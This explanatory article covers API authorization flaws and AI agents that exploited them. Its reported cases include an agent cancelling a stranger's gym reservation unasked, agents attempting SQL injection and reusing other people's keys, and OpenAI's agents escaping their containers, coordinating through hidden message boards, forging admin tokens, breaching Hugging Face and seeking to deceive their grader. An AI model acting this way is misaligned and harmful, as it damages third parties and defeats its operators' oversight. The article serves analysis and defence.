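# AI agents that probe and exploit APIs, and agents that act against their operators' systems

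## APIs, permission checks and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. Many of those actions go through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or work from another. In 2026, some agents given ordinary tasks went beyond what anyone had asked. They tested web services for weaknesses or used passwords and keys they had found, and a few got into the systems of the organizations running them. Not everyone agrees that all of these cases were break-ins.

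The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already raised this possibility that January in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST listed attacks that outsiders can mount on an agent, such as feeding it hostile text or planting a backdoor in its model. It added that a model nobody has tampered with may still threaten security by satisfying the letter of a task in an unwanted way or by pursuing the wrong objective.

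### Requests and replies

An API endpoint is an address where a service accepts requests from other software. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) defines an API as a collection of these endpoints, which operate on data through an agreed protocol. On the web, an endpoint consists of a path, which identifies a resource, and a verb, which specifies the action to perform on it (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026, *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*).

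In a hypothetical example, a company rents out tennis courts by the hour through a phone app. The app doesn't store any bookings. When a customer taps the screen, the app sends a request to the company's server, which replies with a three-digit status code and usually some data. One customer, Ana, has a court on Thursday at six, under booking number 5107.

| What Ana does | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
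| Opens her booking | GET /bookings/5107 | 200 (success), with the court, the hour and her name |
| Cancels it | DELETE /bookings/5107 | 200 (success), and the hour becomes free |
| Opens a booking that does not exist | GET /bookings/9999 | 404 (not found) |

Viewing and cancelling share a path but use different verbs, so they count as separate endpoints. Any program that can send web traffic, not just the app, can send these requests with any number in place of 5107. The server is therefore the only place where the company can reliably refuse a request.

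### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorization means checking whether that caller may perform the requested action. Ana's app logs in once with her password and then attaches a token to each request. The token is a long string that the server accepts as proof that the request comes from Ana's account, but it doesn't prove that she may cancel booking 5107. Passwords, keys and tokens are all credentials. Authentication has to come first, as Chandramouli and Butcher point out, because a server cannot look up the rights of a caller it has not identified.

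The two checks should return different codes when they fail, a 401 if the request has no valid credential and a 403 if the caller is known but lacks permission. Sahin and colleagues treat confusing the two codes as a fault in itself, though a usability one. A customer who gets a 401 instead of a 403 may waste time resetting a valid password.

Object-level authorization determines whether a caller may access a particular record, such as Ana's booking 5107. Function-level authorization determines whether a caller may perform a kind of action. For example, the tennis company's staff can use a separate endpoint to close a court for repairs, but customers can't close any court. Broken object-level authorization (BOLA) is a flaw that lets a caller read or change someone else's record because the service never checks whose record it is. Much of the older literature calls this flaw insecure direct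 object reference (IDOR). *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the National Security Agency and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, uses IDOR to cover broken function-level authorization as well.

### How a missing check goes unnoticed

Any of these checks can be absent from a service that works perfectly for everybody who uses it as intended.

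If the tennis server doesn't check the authentication token, Ana has no reason to suspect a problem, because her app sends one anyway and her booking appears. A stranger with no account would get the same reply.

With BOLA, the server does check the token. Ben is another customer, logged in to his own account. His app lists only his own bookings, so he never needs to request number 5107. If a request for it did arrive with Ben's token, the server would confirm that the token is genuine, find the booking, and show it to him or cancel it. *Active defense*, by Cosgrove, Povel and Reddig, describes the same flaw in a food delivery service, where one customer redirects another's paid-for dinner to a new address. One line of code fixes the flaw in that example by comparing the order's owner with the person making the request.

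The function-level version often goes unnoticed because of how the app is designed. Only staff see the button that closes a court, and a developer can easily assume that hiding the button from customers stops them from closing one. Customers who never see the button never send the request, so nobody learns that the server would have accepted it.

A permission check can also be present and still fail. Chandramouli and Butcher distinguish missing authorization from incorrect authorization, where the program checks the wrong identity, permission or record. The tennis server might confirm that Ben is allowed to cancel bookings without checking whether he is allowed to cancel this one. Chandramouli and Butcher also describe insufficient authorization, where the caller is allowed to see the record but the record contains more than the caller should see. Ana's booking might include a private staff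 note about her that the app doesn't display but the server sends to her phone in every reply.

Flaws of this sort caused large leaks well before AI agents became a concern. The joint advisory from CISA includes a 2019 case in which a US financial company exposed more than 800 million personal files. *AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes a 2025 case that combined two failures. Two researchers logged in to a dormant test account on McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform, with 123456 as both user name and password. They then found an endpoint that returned job applicants' records by number, and by counting downwards they could read other people's chat transcripts and contact details. The failures potentially exposed about 64 million records. The flaw is undisputed, but the vendor disputes the real-world scale and says the researchers viewed only a handful of records.

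### The OWASP list, and why scanners miss these flaws

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) tracks common security flaws in web software and publishes a separate list for APIs, the API Security Top 10. In the latest edition, from 2023, BOLA ranks first, as it did in the original 2019 list. Broken authentication ranks second, broken authorization for individual fields within a record third, and broken function-level authorization fifth, so four of the top five entries are failures of the checks described above. OWASP's general list for web applications overlaps with this one and has broken access control in first place, according to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?*.

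The exact ranking of flaws is less reliable than the overall pattern. Sahin and colleagues cite the security company 42Crunch, which counted 200 API vulnerabilities and exploits from 2024 and 2025 and found that missing authentication was the most frequent flaw of 2025. The 200 cases came from an industry newsletter's coverage, so they partly reflect what people noticed and chose to write about.

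Such simple mistakes survive partly because the usual defenses check for requests that look wrong. In an SQL injection, an attacker puts database commands where a name or a date should be, and a filter can detect them. Ben's request for booking 5107 contains nothing of the kind. Barach calls a BOLA request "byte-for-byte indistinguishable from a legitimate one", which is close to literally true. If booking 5107 belonged to Ben, the same bytes would be harmless. The difference is in who the company's database lists as the booking's owner.

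Automated testing tools run into the same difficulty. Most fuzzers, which are programs that send a service large numbers of generated requests, watch for crashes, but a server that hands Ana's booking to Ben reports success. Many services publish an OpenAPI schema, a machine-readable description of their endpoints and the data each one expects, but Sahin and colleagues note that such schemas cannot express who may access what. A scanner logged in as a single user therefore cannot tell which records belong to somebody else, so testers looking for BOLA generally work with at least two accounts. CISA and its partners warn that some scanning tools cannot detect these flaws. They also consider the flaws hard to prevent outside the development process, because each use case is different and no standard library function fixes them.

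Some attacks can still be detected. Someone who tries thousands of booking numbers in sequence will usually get many 403 and 404 replies, and the joint advisory recommends that organizations watch for them. A single request for the right number is much harder to notice.

Even a refusal can reveal information. If the tennis server answers 403 for bookings that exist and 404 for those that do not, Ben can find out which booking numbers are in use without reading any bookings. The HTTP standard allows a server to answer 404 in both cases to hide this. Probing means sending unusual requests to learn how a service behaves or where its checks fail, and a curious customer, a hired tester and a thief might all do it in the same way.

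Probing for BOLA requires some understanding of what the data mean, which gives language models an advantage over older tools. Cosgrove and colleagues describe a scanner for this flaw sold by their employer, Cloudflare, so they have a commercial interest. The scanner has to work out that a field called "id" in one reply is the order number that another endpoint expects. Field names vary too much between services for fixed rules to work, so Cloudflare uses a language model, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b. An agent that books a tennis court has to make the same kind of inference to do its job.

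### What goes into an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use rather than following a fixed script. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and adjusts the plan, repeating this loop until the task is finished or it needs a person's input.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to book her a court for next Thursday at six. The model interprets the request and picks each step. Its tools let it act. Without one that sends web requests, it could only tell Ana how to book. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits (NIST calls this "scaffolding"). Anthropic adds a fourth component, the environment, which is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. The same agent can do different things on Ana's phone than on a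 laptop inside a company network.

An agent with Ana's token can do whatever the tennis server lets Ana's account do. A server that checks only the token cannot distinguish Ana's requests from her agent's. If the server lacks an object-level check, the agent can cancel Ben's booking, whatever Ana intended when she gave it the token.

The limits on an agent also vary widely in strength. An instruction in the harness never to cancel a booking without asking Ana works only when the model follows it. If the harness instead holds every cancellation until Ana approves it, the limit does not depend on the model's choice, as long as the agent has no other route to the server. A limit that the server enforces is stronger still, because it applies to every route.

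### Principals, operators and API owners

An agent's principals are the people and organizations whose instructions it is meant to follow. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should think and behave, Anthropic counts itself, the businesses that build on its platform and their users as principals. It separates them from third parties, whose interests the model should weigh but whose instructions it need not follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI, developers or users each have a level of authority and the higher level prevails in a conflict. OpenAI also expects an agent to fill in the gaps in vague instructions while limiting side effects, for instance by favoring reversible actions. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production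 models do not yet fully behave as its specification describes.

The operator is the person or organization that runs an agent and is responsible for it. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for businesses that build on its platform.) Ana is the operator if she runs the agent on her own laptop, and an AI developer is the operator when it tests a new model in-house. The API owner is the organization that runs the service an agent sends requests to, which in this example is the tennis company. Neither the API owner nor Ben, who has the most to lose if the agent treats his booking as an obstacle, is normally one of the agent's principals.

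An agent's operator and the owner of the API it calls may be different parties or the same one, and the security problem differs between the two cases. When Ana's agent sends requests to the tennis company's API, the company can't read the agent's instructions or alter its harness, so it controls little beyond its own checks. In the second case, the tennis company might run an agent inside its own systems to clear up duplicate bookings, and give it a staff credential and access to the internal network. The company can then set limits at every point, but it may not have done so where they matter, because many organizations check requests only at the outer edge of their systems. Chandramouli and Butcher describe older designs in which being able to reach a service counted as permission to use it, so an agent that starts inside such a network may never be checked.

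## How an agent on an ordinary task comes to exploit an API

An agent that exploits a web service may have started with a task as ordinary as booking a class or looking up a statistic. Then the class turns out to be full, the page shows only part of a table, or the agent's own harness blocks the site. Many people would give up at that point, but an agent may run through its loop again and try another way to finish the task.

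One such route is to skip the web page and call its endpoints directly, as many legitimate programs do. The page's code specifies which endpoints the browser calls and which parameters (the named values in a request) it sends, and anyone can read that code. An agent with a tool for sending web requests can therefore make the same calls itself. The server may not enforce the page's limits. For example, the tennis company's page might gray out every date more than two weeks away, while the server accepts any date it receives.

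The agent then sends trial requests, changing a value each time and using the reply to decide what to change next. A web developer working with poor documentation does much the same, and there is no clear point where learning how an API works becomes looking for a hole in it. If the server lacks a check, one of the trials may succeed. The harm then depends largely on the HTTP method. A successful GET may show the agent somebody's private data, while a successful DELETE removes a record before the agent learns that it was unprotected.

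### The gym waitlist

On August 10, 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported a case that included all of these steps. A gym-goer named Andrew was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. Men's Fitness identifies him as Andrew Bird, head of AI at the technology company Affinda. The *Andrew Bird* page in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, dates the episode to April 30 and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

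Bird asked the agent to book him into one of his gym's popular morning classes. Minutes later it reported a way to book him in further ahead than the gym allowed. ABC's opening lines, as quoted in *Get fit more quickly with AI!* (2026), put the difference at months, but ABC's fuller account of the agent's report mentions several weeks. In later coverage, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) has months and Men's Fitness has weeks.

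Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's reply from ABC's report. The agent wrote that the API had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It said it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" and the cancellation had gone through, so Bird was now third. Bird told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it answered that it couldn't add the person back.

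The server failed to enforce two separate restrictions. The limit on how early a member may book is a business rule that applies to everyone, and the server evidently didn't apply it to the agent's requests. The cancellation flaw was BOLA, since the server let Bird's account cancel someone else's reservation. The agent would also have needed a way to refer to that reservation. A commenter under Schneier's post inferred that the gym must have exposed its full waitlist. If so, the API also sent callers more data than they should see.

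According to Men's Fitness, the software checked permission when somebody made a reservation or joined a waitlist, but apparently not when somebody cancelled. This helps explain why the damage was permanent. Bird's account could remove a stranger from the waitlist, but the check on joining would have stopped it from putting them back, and the stranger would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue. Bird could presumably have cancelled an early booking in his own name.

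The agent described the cancellation as a test, but a request that reveals a missing check on cancelling also carries out the cancellation. The agent could have told Bird that the check seemed to be missing without sending the request, or asked him before sending it.

How far the agent exceeded its instructions depends partly on how one reads Bird's second request. In ABC's account, he asked whether a move was possible, which calls for an answer, not an action. The request could also be read as a wish to jump the queue, and the same commenter wondered why Bird was alarmed when he moved up. But the move he asked about, to the top of the queue, would have moved three people down one place each. The agent instead removed one person altogether and still left Bird two places short of the top. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), described the removal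 as a way of achieving the task that the user had neither intended nor explicitly approved.

The evidence for this story is thin. It consists of Bird's account and the chat messages that ABC published, and nobody outside the story has confirmed it. ABC named neither the gym nor the software company, and the company told the broadcaster that it doesn't discuss specific security matters. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported considerable public skepticism, because Bird's employer sells AI products to other businesses. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* remarks that some stories of agents going too far feel like marketing stunts. The story is still plausible. Bird had the agent draft an email disclosing the flaw to the software company and approved it before it went out, so the company could contradict him. The flaw is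 also of the most common kind on OWASP's list.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that any harness could have produced the same result. He added that the latest models from the top labs will usually reject this kind of behavior. He gave no figures, and one of those labs had its own agents on the open web that spring.

### Records in a link scanner

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents had used a wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Outside researchers soon began looking for more such activity. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names the wiki's agents had given themselves and the phrases they reused. An online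 group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

Transluce, a nonprofit lab that works on AI oversight, then found a much larger set of traces. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published tens of thousands of queries that agents had apparently sent through urlquery.net. This security service opens a web address on a user's behalf and reports what happens, which is useful for checking a suspicious link. The agents appear to have used it to get around limits on their own internet access, by having the service visit addresses for them and reading the results in its reports.

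On March 6, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics couldn't get them with a direct request. A service that turns web pages into text didn't work either, so the agent wrote a small program and put it inside a web address. Thousands of urlquery.net requests from mid-April onward use the same technique. Cable and colleagues also found bursts of simpler lookups from November 2025, some of them for historical theme park statistics, but they are less confident that the same agents were responsible.

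The Thai case involved evading restrictions, with no attempt to exploit a flaw in the site that held the data. Attempts of that sort followed in May and June, against three sites:

- On May 25 and 26, agents targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library. They tried SQL injection and also path traversal, which asks a server for files outside the folder it means to share.
- On May 28, they targeted Data USA, a free platform that pools US government statistics.
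- On June 20 and 21, they targeted data collections at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body.

The tasks had nothing to do with security, and in each case the agents resorted to exploits after failing to get the data by normal means. They sent only a few attack requests to each site, and Cable and colleagues saw no evidence that any of the requests worked.

Agents got further in Australia, where the prime minister announced on the day the report came out that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government system holding Medicare data. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the most recent activity Transluce found, from September, seemed to include failed attempts to get into a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI had announced stricter controls on its unreleased models on August 18.

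### 200,000 requests about school statistics

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can save pages on demand. If an agent asks it to save the address of an API request, the archive sends that request and stores the reply, which the agent can then read. The archive also keeps a public copy, timestamped to the second.

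On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the Civil Rights Data Collection, a US Department of Education website with statistics about schools. The site's API takes code numbers for the survey year, the measure and the state. Agents often worked out what the year codes meant by trying them in order. Code 9, for example, stood for the 2017–18 school year.

The combination of codes matches a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well an AI system finds obscure facts on the web. The question asks which of South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia had the highest ratio of school counselors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying that year. Whoever ran the agents was apparently grading them on a search task. So many requests related to one question in one day suggest that many copies of an agent were working on it, though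 the records can't confirm that.

Late that morning by its own clock, the archive recorded requests with nine unusual values for the state within about 40 seconds. They included zero, a negative number, two codes that look too high for any state, and a blank. The other four were different ways of writing two states in a single request. A basic SQL injection followed, but it failed. Its text was meant to turn the filter for one state into a condition that is always true, which would make a poorly secured server return the rows for every state.

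Cable and colleagues say the purpose of the nine earlier values is unclear without the agents' reasoning. Some of them have an innocent explanation. Four look like attempts to get data for several states in one request, which would make it easier to answer a question that compares four states. The injection might have had the same purpose, but it differs in kind from the earlier requests because it can only work if the server wrongly treats data as a command.

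The agents had little to gain, since the department publishes these statistics anyway. A spokesperson said the department had observed no impact on its services. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's agents "hacked" the department, but the only known attempt failed.

In a similar case, on May 28 and June 9, the archive captured 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. The requests concerned Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them, or about 1.4%, carried attack text instead of an ordinary query, and all thirteen apparently failed. Canada said it had no indication that its systems were compromised, according to *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg.

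These two attempts were part of a much larger body of activity that was aggressive but stopped short of hacking. Cable and colleagues list targets that include the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Securities and Exchange Commission and agencies in five states. Agents often used the sites in ways the owners hadn't intended and sometimes broke explicit usage policies. The researchers haven't found agents reaching non-public information in any of these datasets.

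### Other people's keys

An agent can also get past a check by using somebody else's credential. The FBI runs a service that supplies crime statistics to programs that present an API key, a string that identifies the account making the request. Almost anyone could get such a key. According to the researcher Kenneth DeGraff, whose findings Fortune (2026) reported, agents found and reused keys that other people had left exposed.

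The FBI's server worked correctly, since it requires a valid key and the agents supplied one. The statistics are public, so the agents gained little they couldn't have got with their own account. Their use of the key harms its owner, because all the traffic appears to come from the owner's account, which may hit any limits the service sets.

DeGraff linked part of the activity to Vanderbilt University, where a public page of visitor statistics showed some of these agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they also exposed one user's key by writing it, along with their FBI queries, into a log that anyone could read.

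Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, found signs that agents were looking for credentials more widely. Smalley reports that the company examined activity between March and September 20 and counted 55 websites that agents had targeted. They include those of the Mayo Clinic and the US public health agency CDC, as well as the FBI's site for exploring crime data. Most of the data the agents collected was public. But the company also found attempts to create accounts and to locate exposed configuration files, which often contain passwords and keys. Asymmetric, which sells forensics services, published only days after starting its investigation, so the count may well change.

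Much less is known about the alleged scanning of a United Nations data hub. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reports that the activity took place within three months. In security work, a scan usually means a search for weaknesses, but on a service like urlquery.net it can mean only opening a page. The count alone doesn't show whether the hub received 16,000 searches for weaknesses, which would be a serious matter, or 16,000 page loads, which would be a nuisance.

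### Whose agents they were

The evidence that ties these cases to OpenAI varies a good deal in strength.

| Target | Link to OpenAI | Access gained |
|---|---|---|
| Data USA | Direct link to agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own | No sign that the exploits worked |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Direct link to the same agents; OpenAI has acknowledged involvement in the Australian incidents | No sign in the urlquery.net records that the exploits worked |
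| US Department of Education | Strong circumstantial evidence | Public statistics; the injection failed |
| FBI crime-statistics service | Tracing by outside researchers | Public statistics, through other people's keys |
| UN data hub | Alleged | Unclear from the number of scans |
| University of New Mexico | Suspected, with no direct link | No sign that the exploits worked |
| Library and Archives Canada | Not confidently attributed | No indication of compromise, according to Canada |

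OpenAI has confirmed only the wiki agents as its own. Cable and colleagues link the incidents involving Data USA and the Australian institute to those agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. In particular, the urlquery.net requests that packed programs into web addresses collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. Two unrelated operators could have stopped on the same day by chance, but it is more likely that a single operator shut something down.

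In the Department of Education case, the benchmark question identifies the task but not the operator, because Google has made DeepSearchQA public and anyone can run an agent on it. A better clue to the operator is an extra tag beginning with "oai", which appeared in more than 10,000 requests. Of those requests, 99.6% used the codes for the benchmark question. In the example that Cable and colleagues give, the digits after "oai" correspond to a clock time about 16 seconds before the archive saved the page, so the tag may have been meant to make each address unique and get the archive to fetch a fresh copy. An impostor could have added the tag, but would have had little reason to in June, when no outsider had reported on these agents.

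OpenAI says it has contacted dozens of affected organizations, including governments and universities, according to the Ukrainian news article *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* (Сизов, 2026). The article also cites a New York Times report that names the Department of Education among the targets.

News reports have sometimes overlooked these differences. Nolan attributes all three attacks to OpenAI's agents, but Transluce directly linked the agents only to the attacks on Data USA and the Australian institute, not to the one on the University of New Mexico.

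Like OpenAI's agents, models from other developers tried to get around websites' restrictions. In an October 2026 post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, volunteers report that during runs of public benchmarks, MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 tried to get past a registration requirement at the EPA and checks meant to keep bots out. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt succeeded. Other October posts describe cases in which both the model and the operator are unknown, including one in which an agent split a program across 42 web addresses to answer an exam question about a jazz recording.

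### What public logs leave out

urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt recorded the requests that passed through them. Their logs don't contain the task that the operator set, the instructions in the harness or the text the model produced while choosing its next step. An agent that sent an injection may have labeled it an attack in its reasoning, or treated it as one more way to phrase a query. Its operator may have forbidden such requests or never mentioned them. The log would look the same in every case.

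The logs also can't show how the behavior arose. Cable and colleagues see a progression from simple lookups in November to evasion in March and exploits in May. They consider this progression consistent with agents having learned the behavior during training, but they don't consider it proof.

urlquery.net's public records may also be missing successful attacks, because they exclude private scans and agents could have reached the same sites by other routes. Cable and colleagues therefore don't rule out that some attempts worked. Smalley reports that Asymmetric's researchers also found evidence that agents had used unusual tactics to erase records.

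Researchers can find injection attempts by searching logs for the injected text, but a BOLA request contains no distinctive text to search for. The public datasets may therefore overstate how much agents rely on crude injections and understate how often they request a record that nobody protected.

In the gym case, by contrast, Bird's agent explained in plain words what it had done, but no public server log shows the requests it sent. The agent wrote that explanation afterward, so it may not reflect what led to the cancellation. An operator can have both kinds of evidence if it records the model's reasoning alongside every request.

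## Agents that broke into their own operators' systems

OpenAI used server logs and the models' reasoning to reconstruct a break-in by its own agents in the summer of 2026. Over about ten weeks, agents that should have had no contact with the internet or with each other took control of a server in OpenAI's research network. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By July 19, others had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. OpenAI published its full account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on August 26, and neither company disputes that these were break-ins.

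### The package server

OpenAI ran each agent in a container, an isolated compartment with its own files and tools. For many tasks, the container had no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let the containers connect to an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. This software fetched packages from the internet, kept copies and sent them to the containers on request.

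The arrangement reduced contact with the outside, as OpenAI intended, but it left one machine, the Artifactory server, connected to both the containers and the internet. Many workloads logged in to it with a shared credential, which showed that a request came from the research environment but not which agent had sent it.

At each stage of the break-in, agents used something that the network trusted to get around a barrier.

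| Date | What agents gained | Trusted component they misused | Isolation they defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | A way to exchange messages | Artifactory's shared storage | Separation between agents |
| May 26 | Internet access | Artifactory's own internet connection | The block on outside traffic |
| June 26 | Administrator rights on Artifactory | Its renewal of login tokens | The limits on an ordinary account |
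| July 8 | Messages and internet access again | Folder names and download functions on the rebuilt server | OpenAI's repairs after the outage |
| July 10–13 | Control of Hugging Face servers | Leaked user credentials and the service that processes uploaded datasets | The barrier between users' files and Hugging Face's own machines |
| July 13–19 | Administrator access to Artifactory, then to a research cluster | Artifactory's package processing, its signing key and the operating system underneath | The barrier between Artifactory and the rest of the cluster |

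### From a note to administrator access

Some of the earliest misuse came from agents whose tasks had nothing to do with security. On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from Google Drive files it couldn't reach. It tried to get the Artifactory server to send a request that the agent couldn't send itself, a technique called server-side request forgery. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't download, so it left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

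Leaving the note required no exploit, because the shared credential let agents write to the server, where other agents could read what they wrote. By the next day, several agents had found notes like this one and begun to leave their own. The containers kept each agent's files and programs separate, but all the agents used the same server.

On May 26, agents succeeded in using request forgery to make Artifactory contact outside addresses for them, though their containers still had no internet connection of their own. Agents had used urlquery.net in much the same way, but this time the intermediary was a machine inside the operator's own network. Agents passed the technique on through their notes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access in late May, and also saw an agent using the message board.

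By late June, some of the agents misusing Artifactory were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a specified vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. On June 26, agents in one of these runs found a broken authentication flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens. The server accepted a forged token and issued a genuine administrator token in return. The agents then created administrator accounts and installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server.

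OpenAI had a chance to stop this a day later, on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged a sweep of the research network and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They recognized that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4.

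The outage led to a proper investigation, and on July 5 responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that somebody had taken over the server. They shut it down and rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads, and blocked the flaw in token renewal. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board on June 27, so the finding evidently hadn't reached those leaders. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

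### The rebuilt server

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, examined the next six days in detail, studying the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. In the data they describe, the new batch of agents began running at about 21:00 UTC on July 7 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI's own timeline shows an agent reaching an outside website at six minutes past midnight, so the repairs had held for about three hours of testing.

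OpenAI had closed the old routes, but the rebuilt server still let agents create folders without logging in and put messages in the folder names. Late on July 8, an agent stuck on its ExploitGym task posted a request for help this way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had set up a smaller board that afternoon, after the rebuild, but this one became the main channel.

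On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines hosting their containers. When one of them tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection as designed. The agent got out through Artifactory instead, which ran on another machine and relayed its traffic.

That day, agents also took over a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Anyone on the internet could use the application without logging in, and the agents exploited it to run their own commands. From then on, they could send requests from a computer that OpenAI didn't control. The weakness was in the customer's application, and Modal says its platform and the isolation between its customers were not compromised.

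### Into Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion began on July 10, when an agent found 14 of other people's Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed it to write to the platform, and posted them to the message board. The credentials were valid, like the FBI keys that agents had reused elsewhere.

The credentials gave the agents the rights of ordinary users. To gain more access, they exploited the service that opens uploaded datasets and shows visitors a preview. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's production machines to return its files, including credentials for the company's internal systems. That afternoon, a second previously unknown flaw let agents run commands on the machines.

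Agents had administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together) less than 13 hours after first running code on one machine. They ran code on 41 of its dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and staff messaging platform, and used a private network credential to get past a barrier around the source code. One agent opened a draft change to a private repository, but nobody merged it.

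Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them but couldn't identify it. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had already worked out how to compute the flags without exploiting anything. These agents had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a grader would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for details of the grader that would help them deceive it. This finding partly corrects the first explanation of the motive from OpenAI (2026), which described the models on July 21 as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of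 earlier attempts. The two aims overlapped heavily, and the investigators didn't check the classifications closely.

OpenAI's version of the grader did not make this check, so agents could have submitted the flags they had computed days earlier. Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions or evade automated security checks, mostly to fool the grader or remove an immediate obstacle.

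### Administrator access to an OpenAI cluster

OpenAI treats the attacks on its own network after the rebuild as a separate chain of events that didn't contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. One attack began on July 9, when an agent replaced a trusted test program in Artifactory's store with its own software. Any machine that later requested the program could have run the agent's version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

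On July 13, agents exploited the way Artifactory processed a certain type of package to run commands on the rebuilt server. They stole its signing key, the secret it used to sign login tokens. Anyone with the key could produce an administrator token that Artifactory would accept.

Six days later, agents running a different internal model found and used the stolen key. Earlier agents had left it, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of Artifactory readable without a login. The new agents could make an administrator token whenever they needed one, without repeating the original exploit. In another run that day, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to break out of Artifactory's container and take over the machine it ran on. From there, agents reached other systems and gained administrator access to the research cluster.

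OpenAI's timeline shows how much happened between detection and containment:

- At 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity under Artifactory's accounts.
- At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a cloud store. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool itself.
- At 15:59, agents gained full control of a machine in the cluster.
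- At 17:34, an agent retrieved a flag by exploiting a program in the way the test intended.
- At 17:37, responders began stopping the runs.

The alert therefore came more than five and a half hours before anyone began to stop the agents. In the cleanup, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had served as message boards.

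Hugging Face detected the intrusion well before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The connection emerged on July 20. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the incident. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. Because Hugging Face had matching evidence, the attribution is much firmer than for most of the traces on public websites.

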